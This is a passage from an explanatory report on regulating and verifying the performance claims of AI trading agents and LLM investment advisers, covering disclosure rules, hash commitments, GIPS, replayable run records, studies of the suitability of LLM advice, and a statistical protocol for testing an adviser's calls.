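The law firm Pickard Djinis and Pisarri (2021) notes that hypothetical performance sent in reply to a client's unsolicited request does not count as an advertisement. A cautious customer who asks for a backtest may therefore receive fewer explanations with it than an advertisement must include. Laws against fraud still apply to the reply.

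The SEC's staff has since relaxed its reading of some requirements. *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) allows an adviser to advertise a Sharpe ratio before fees if it labels the ratio clearly and shows the whole portfolio's returns both before and after fees. If an account beats Treasury bills by 10% a year before fees, with a volatility of 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 1.0, but a 2% yearly fee would reduce it to 0.8. The guidance also allows an adviser to show the gross return of a few selected investments alongside the whole portfolio's results. Those results help readers judge whether the selected investments are representative of the portfolio, but they don't reveal other portfolios or strategies that the adviser has abandoned.

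According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Provides Additional Marketing Rule Flexibility With New FAQs*, a January 2026 update gave advisers more room to deduct the fees past clients actually paid when advertising net returns, even if new clients will pay more. If an account gained 10% and its owner paid 0.5% in fees, the advertised net return could be 9.5%, although a new client paying 1.5% would have kept only 8.5%. The SEC staff's answers have no legal force, and the general ban on misleading advertisements still applies.

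A CFTC rule requires advisers and fund operators in futures and other derivatives to print a standard warning beside simulated results, even if they are exempt from registration. The CFTC also warns the public that AI can't predict the future or sudden market changes. That is sensible advice about guaranteed returns, but it goes too far as a general statement, since a forecast can be useful without being certain.

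European Union rules on simulated returns are in some ways stricter than the SEC's rule. Investment firms must show at least five years of past returns, or the full history if shorter, and warn that past returns are not a reliable guide to future ones. Simulated returns must be based on the real past returns of the same or a very similar investment, or of its underlying index or asset. This requirement suits a new fund that follows an existing index, but it is hard to apply to an LLM agent whose trades were all simulated. Firms also cannot base forecasts of future returns on simulated past returns, while the SEC's rule allows projections under its conditions for hypothetical performance. The United Kingdom has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

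### Sellers and chatbots outside the rules

The SEC's marketing rule covers only investment advisers that are registered with the SEC or should be. Smaller advisers generally register with a US state instead and follow its rules. Publishers of general investment newsletters are usually exempt under the 1985 Supreme Court decision *Lowe v. SEC* if they don't tailor their advice to individual readers. A newsletter that sends the same AI stock picks to every subscriber can therefore advertise its record without showing one-, five- and ten-year returns.

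How the law treats sellers of trading software depends on what they sell. Selling a program that users configure and run on their own accounts may not count as giving investment advice. But if the seller manages the money or promises profits from the seller's own efforts, the arrangement may count as advice or as a security. For example, Ballard Spahr reports that the SEC treats TSAI's bot rentals as unregistered securities. Bots that trade only cryptocurrencies may fall outside securities law if the coins are not securities, although the CFTC can still pursue fraud.

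General-purpose chatbots are the least settled case. A company that charges for an assistant that can write code, plan holidays and discuss stocks is not obviously in the business of investment advice. But a chatbot that recommends trades after asking about a user's savings is giving personal advice, which the newsletter exemption does not cover. US courts have not drawn a clear line between the two. In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority warned retail investors in 2025 about relying on public AI tools for investment decisions, but the warning places no duty on the tools' providers.

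These rules also generally don't apply to researchers and contest organisers who publish results without selling advice or investments. They can post a paper on a preprint server without reporting returns after fees or including a standard warning, although the same paper may count as an advertisement if it is favourable to an adviser's own strategy and the adviser sends it to clients.

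## What verified outcome evidence requires

A trading record counts as verified outcome evidence if it contains every decision, the trader committed to each decision before its outcome, someone other than the claimant confirmed the record, and the scoring rule was set in advance. A reviewer has to check whether the decisions happened as stated, whether any are missing, and whether the results show skill.

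A broker can confirm that the trades behind a 30% gain happened, but showing that the owner has no losing accounts elsewhere, or that the gain came from skill, requires different evidence.

### Grades of evidence

| Evidence | Did the decisions happen as stated? | Is the record complete? | Can it show skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Unknown, because the owner can edit it | Unknown | No |
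| Backtest | No trades took place, but outsiders can repeat the calculation if they have the code and data | Only with a list of every trial | Weakly, if nothing leaked and the developer corrected for the search |
| Paper trading | Yes, if a third party received the orders in advance, though the fills are estimates | Only if the owner registered every account | Yes, with realistic costs and enough time |
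| Broker-confirmed account | Yes, including fills and fees | Only for that account | Yes, with enough time, if the owner didn't pick it from several |
| Independently verified full record | Yes | Yes, as far as the verifier could look | Yes, with enough time |

Evidence lower in the table is harder to fake, but it doesn't always provide more information about skill. A ten-year backtest of one rule that its developer registered in advance can be more informative than a three-week-old real account. The minimum track record length gives a first estimate of how much time is enough.

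### Commitments and timestamps

A forecaster can prove that a forecast existed before its outcome without revealing it in advance:

1. **Write.** Put all the calls in a file and add a long random text.
2. **Hash.** Run the file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns it into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result.
3. **Timestamp.** Before the market opens, send the hash to a service that signs it together with the current time, or write it to a public blockchain.
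4. **Reveal.** Publish the file after the outcome. Anyone can hash it again and compare the two results.

The random text keeps the calls secret. Without it, a file listing "buy", "hold" or "sell" for 20 known stocks would have about 3.5 billion possible versions, and a computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match. The timestamp has to come from someone else because people can set back the clocks on their own computers.

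Someone can still commit to many forecasts and reveal only the best one. Software can combine thousands of hashes into one and later prove that a particular file was among them, without revealing the others. A single published hash could therefore cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten weekly binary predictions.

To prevent this, forecasters can register under a verified name, number their files and agree to reveal every file by a fixed date, with any file they don't reveal counting as wrong. This works only if someone checks that nobody has registered under several names. The hash doesn't prove that an AI made the forecast or that anyone traded on it.

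### Brokers and public blockchains

Confirmation from a broker, or from the custodian that holds the assets, is useful only if it reaches the verifier directly. The verifier then matches each order in the agent's log to a fill in the broker's records and separates profits from deposits. If an account grows from $10,000 to $15,500 after its owner adds $5,000, the profit is $500. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the two balances might infer a 55% gain, but the real return is between about 3% and 5%, depending on when the deposit arrived.

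An owner can still open two accounts, place opposite bets and report only the winning account. If one gains 30% and the other loses 30%, the broker will truthfully confirm the gain. The verifier can ask the broker for a list of all the owner's accounts, but the owner may have others at different brokers. The broker also sees only the orders, so it can't rule out that a person placed them and credited the AI.

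On a public blockchain, anyone can read an account's trades without asking a broker. Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena used in its first season, works this way. But accounts there have addresses instead of names, and one person can create thousands of them at almost no cost. Someone who announces an address only after it has made money may have chosen it from many.

Announcing the account's address before the first trade fixes that problem. The owner could still hedge in a secret account, or use the secret account to move profits into the public one by selling it a thinly traded coin below the coin's value.

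### What GIPS verification covers

CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, designed its voluntary *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) to stop firms from showing only their best accounts. A firm that adopts the standards must apply them to its whole business. It groups its accounts into composites, each covering one strategy, and every real, fee-paying account the firm controls must belong to at least one.

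Closed accounts stay in a composite's history. A firm must initially show at least five years of returns, or the composite's whole life if that is shorter, and build up to at least ten. It must deduct trading costs and can't join a backtest to a real record. It also can't annualize returns for periods of less than a year, so a 5% gain in one month can't appear as 80% a year.

A firm may hire an outside verifier, but verification covers less than many customers would expect. The verifier tests whether the firm's policies for maintaining composites and for calculating, presenting and distributing returns comply with the standards, and whether the firm applied them throughout the business. Verified firms must state that verification gives no assurance about the accuracy of any specific performance report. To get that assurance, a firm can pay for a separate performance examination of one composite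 or fund.

In similar guidance, CFA Institute (2025) prohibits pension funds and other asset owners from describing a particular fund as verified. It also explains that the standards contain requirements that the verifier does not have to test.

The standards also allow some selection of results. Firms can choose whether to include accounts that pay no fees, and they need composites only for strategies that they manage for, or offer to, separate client accounts. A firm could therefore test 20 trading agents with its own money, close 19 of them and market the best, although the general ban on misleading performance might still apply. Firms must keep a closed composite on their list for at least five years, but they can immediately remove closed funds with limited distribution, a category that includes most hedge funds.

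GIPS is even less useful for a chatbot that only gives advice. A company can't turn its chatbot's recommendations into a GIPS record, however carefully it logs them, because composites contain only accounts that the firm controls. Assets on which the firm only advises don't count towards its total assets either.

### Trial ledgers

A trial ledger lists every strategy a developer or agent tested. Without one, outsiders can't calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. Xu and colleagues recommend that the ledger also record failed candidates, changes made after seeing returns, and the decision to stop searching.

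The ledger is most reliable if testing a strategy automatically creates an entry, as in Gencay's system. The agent had no other way to test a strategy, so it couldn't leave out a failure.

A developer could still run 10,000 backtests on another computer and enter only the winner in the ledger. The software would record that trial correctly, but the other 9,999 would be missing. Xu and colleagues point out that logging can't recover exploration done before it began. The only reliable protection is to test the strategy on data that didn't exist during the search.

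Developers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Gencay excluded the deliberately leaky strategy from the ledger because its Sharpe ratio of 35 would have distorted the correction for the others. That was reasonable, but developers should record such exclusions before they see any results.

### Run records that others can replay

A run record contains the agent's inputs, the model's output and the orders that followed. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that produces such records for agents managing a simulated $1 million in S&P 500 stocks.

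Every item in the data is labeled with the time it became available. The agent gets access to a news article 30 minutes after publication and to a company filing when the US regulator accepts it. The software stores a hash of the data with each run, so outsiders can check that they have the same version. It also recalculates the return with trading costs from zero to twice the normal level, reports whether the portfolio followed its risk limits, and issues a certificate with the result of its leak checks.

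Cai and colleagues also used stored answers to test the parts of an agent separately. Six LLM analysts rated up to 50 stocks using different kinds of evidence. The researchers saved these ratings and gave the same ones to five models, each of which chose how much of every stock to hold for two months. The table shows by how many percentage points each model beat an equal split among the top-rated stocks. In a separate test with DeepSeek analysts, the models changed their holdings every day.

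| Model choosing the holdings | Lead with GPT-5 analysts | Lead with DeepSeek analysts | Return with daily changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.3 | −1.0 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +3.6 | −1.6 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.9 | −5.8 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | +1.1 | −6.9 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.1 | −7.9 | 5.1% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the analysts mattered more than the choice of model for the final step. The saved ratings make this a fair comparison, but the first two columns come from a single decision date, and a few stocks with strong trends could have produced the pattern. GPT-5 led both columns but came last with daily changes, where each model had only one run. Cai and colleagues describe the returns as upper limits rather than proof of skill, because the simulator ignores the effect of orders on prices.

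All five models received a passing certificate, which relies partly on their reported knowledge cutoffs. Opus 4.7 had the smallest gap between its cutoff, about January 2026, and the start of the test in March. The researchers had also revised their prompts using data that overlapped with the test. The leak certificate can't detect this, so their software flags the risk in a separate checklist on every run.

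Even when records are replayable, a developer can cheat by running the same agent many times and publishing only the best run. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 50 runs would beat the agent's average by about 10 points. The published record would still replay perfectly, and a check that randomizes future data would find no leak.

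Good records also have to start early. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a live system that stored all 1,632 of its LLM calls but began storing the complete input only on 12 April, so developers can rerun only later decisions. To test a change to a prompt, they first rerun the old prompt on the same inputs to measure how much the answers vary without the change. Otherwise, they might mistake random variation for an improvement.

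If an LLM judge scored the decisions, the record should include its answers too. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for LLM portfolio managers, saves each judge's scores so that others can recompute the published figures exactly. Recomputing them checks the arithmetic but doesn't show that the judge was right. Saved answers are also easy to edit. A developer can reduce the risk of tampering by sending a hash of each answer to a third party as soon as the answer arrives, or by asking the model's vendor to sign each answer.

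Cao and colleagues apply a sensible rule to such logs in their test of agents that build backtests. An agent can fail a check because of its internal log, for example if the log reveals data from after the cutoff, but it can pass only on the basis of what it delivers to the user.

### Keeping score of advice

An adviser's record should include every recommendation with its time, horizon, probability, benchmark and model version, along with the client's question and circumstances. It should also include every "hold" and every refusal. Otherwise, an adviser could make no recommendations in difficult weeks, and nobody would know how a client who followed its advice all year would have done.

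The quality of the advice is separate from what the client did with it. Suppose a chatbot recommends buying a stock at $100 and holding it for one month, and the stock ends the month at $110. The client hesitates, buys at $106, panics and sells at $101. Following the recommendation would have gained 10%, but the client lost 4.7%. The 10% gain is evidence about the forecast. The client's loss matters if the company claims that its customers do well, because advice isn't much use to people who can't follow it.

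A client's profit doesn't show that the advice was suitable. Someone who needs their savings for rent in three months shouldn't put them all in one stock, even if it then rises by 20%. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that suitability depends on a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity to bear losses, given their income, savings and time horizon. The study found that LLMs relied almost entirely on stated willingness.

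Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how this reliance affects advice when people's answers change. They used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. About 41% chose a different answer, out of four, the second time. The researchers then asked seven models what share of savings 800 of these households should hold in stocks, changing only the answer about risk and keeping the other facts from 2007.

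For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. On a different scale, which ran from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 households that answered 0, regardless of their age or wealth.

Some change is reasonable, because people's attitudes do change. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much weight a model should give an answer from its retest correlation, ρ, and the share of the answer that the household's other facts predict, R²:

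weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

When a person's answer changes by one level, the estimate of their attitude should therefore change by about a third of a level. This rule would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The estimate treats all other variation between the two answers as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis probably changed some people's minds. A retest over six months without a crisis produced similar swings in advice, so the crisis isn't the main explanation.

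This is strong evidence that one unreliable answer can determine the advice. The researchers measured recommendations, not outcomes, so it isn't evidence that clients lost money. They also note that a human adviser who followed the answer as closely would have the same problem.

Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had the bad side effect of raising the average stock recommendation for people unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. Asking a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test in which the client corrected the first answer, the question reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded to a real change if the client confirmed it.

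In Cao and colleagues' test, though, agents asked about only 54% to 64% of the details that the simulated investor hadn't mentioned. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models' default risk profiles also differ. Llama leaned towards low risk, while GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. A suitability test should therefore present the same client several times with small changes, and the adviser's record should include any questions it asked.

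### A protocol for 20 calls a week

Suppose an AI adviser claims that 55% of its stock calls are right. Someone could test this claim as follows:

1. **List.** Before the test, fix a list of 100 large stocks and the date when the test ends.
2. **Calls.** Every Friday evening, the adviser chooses 20 of the stocks. For each one, it gives a probability that the stock will do better than the median stock on the list in the following week.
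3. **Commitment.** It sends the file to an independent recorder and publishes the hash.
4. **Outcome.** The recorder measures each stock's return from Monday's open to Friday's close. To remove market exposure, the recorder subtracts the stock's beta, estimated from the previous year, times the index's return.
5. **Score.** A call is right if the stock ends on the predicted side of the median. A probability of exactly 50%, a "hold" or a refusal counts as half right. If the file is late or missing, all 20 calls count as wrong.
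6. **Test.** On the end date, the recorder averages the weekly scores and calculates the t-statistic of their lead over 50%.

Half of the stocks on the list always beat the median, so an adviser who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average in any market. Each week's calls end before the next week's begin, so their outcomes don't overlap. For overlapping calls, Wang treats decisions from the same day as one cluster and weights them by the number of days they share.

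Calls within a week can still be correlated. If the average correlation between their results is ρ, an adviser without skill has weekly scores with a standard deviation of:

50% × √((1 + 19ρ) / 20)

If the true hit rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate over 20 independent calls is 11.2 percentage points. If each pair of calls has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to 19.0 points, and the 20 calls contain only as much information as about seven independent ones. The table shows how long a test must run to have an 80% chance of producing a t-statistic above 2.

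| Average correlation | Independent calls per week | If 55% of calls are right | If 52% of calls are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 weeks | 5 years |
| 0.05 | 10 | 79 weeks | 9 years |
| 0.1 | 7 | 117 weeks | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 3 | 270 weeks | 32 years |

The recorder needs to estimate the correlation to choose the test's end date, but not to calculate the t-statistic, because the spread of the weekly scores already reflects the correlation. If the recorder expects a correlation of 0.1, the test should last 117 weeks, a little over two years, and the adviser will need to get about 53.5% of its 2,340 calls right.

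Treating all 2,340 calls as independent would lower the pass mark to 52.1% and raise an unskilled adviser's chance of passing from about 2% to 12%. If the recorder instead checked the t-statistic every week and stopped as soon as it passed 2, an unskilled adviser would have roughly a one-in-five chance of passing at some point, even if the recorder already knew the spread of the weekly scores.

The Brier score provides a second check, using the adviser's stated probabilities. If the adviser gives every call a 55% chance of being right, its Brier score beats that of a constant 50% forecast only if more than 52.5% of the calls are right. Confirming that the adviser beats the constant forecast on this score takes four times as long as testing its share of right calls, or about nine years with a correlation of 0.1. The share of right calls is therefore the better main test, but the Brier score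 can reveal whether an adviser often claims 90% confidence without good reason.

The recorder should also report the return after trading costs. If right and wrong calls both typically end 3% from the median, following an adviser who is right 55% of the time earns (0.55 − 0.45) × 3% = 0.3% per call. Paying 5 basis points (0.05%) to buy and another 5 to sell would leave 0.2%.

### Using verified records for training

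A developer who wants to train a model on an adviser's track record should first require that the record be complete. Suppose an adviser without skill makes 100 calls, gets 50 right and deletes half of the mistakes. The remaining record has 50 right calls and 25 wrong ones, a success rate of 67%. A model trained on it would learn that this adviser's reasoning works.

The record should also contain exactly what the adviser knew at the time and mark any decisions that a person changed. Each outcome needs a rule for judging it, set before the call, and a record of when it became known. If a call made on Friday resolves a week later, the developer can't use its outcome to train a model that is then tested on the days in between.

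Verified outcomes still depend partly on luck and are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,340 calls contain about as much information as 800 independent ones.

The independent recorder should keep some later weeks back until training is finished, so that the developer can test the model on them.

### Copying, secrecy and new models

A verified record shows how a strategy worked in the past, but publishing the strategy can stop it from working. In the protocol, each call earns 0.2% after ordinary costs. If 1,000 people each put $10,000 into the same call, their $10 million in orders can move the price of a stock with $1 billion in daily trading by about 0.2%, which would erase the profit. Other traders may also find the pattern on their own, so the recorder should keep scoring the adviser after it passes.

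Owners who keep a strategy secret can publish hashes of their files every week, give the full files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and release the files a year later. Until then, people outside the agreement have to trust the auditor, which is harder if the owner is paying for the audit.

Neither openness nor an auditor can solve the problem created by a change of model. Under GIPS, a firm that takes over another firm's strategy can link the old returns to its own only if substantially all the decision-makers come with the strategy and their process remains intact. By the same logic, replacing the language model in a trading agent should start a new record, because the model makes the decisions.

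Few developers will keep the same model for the 117 weeks the protocol requires. They can instead register the whole service, including a rule for when and how they replace the model, and let the recorder score it without interruption. The result would be evidence about the company's ability to maintain a good adviser, but customers would still know little about a newly installed model.
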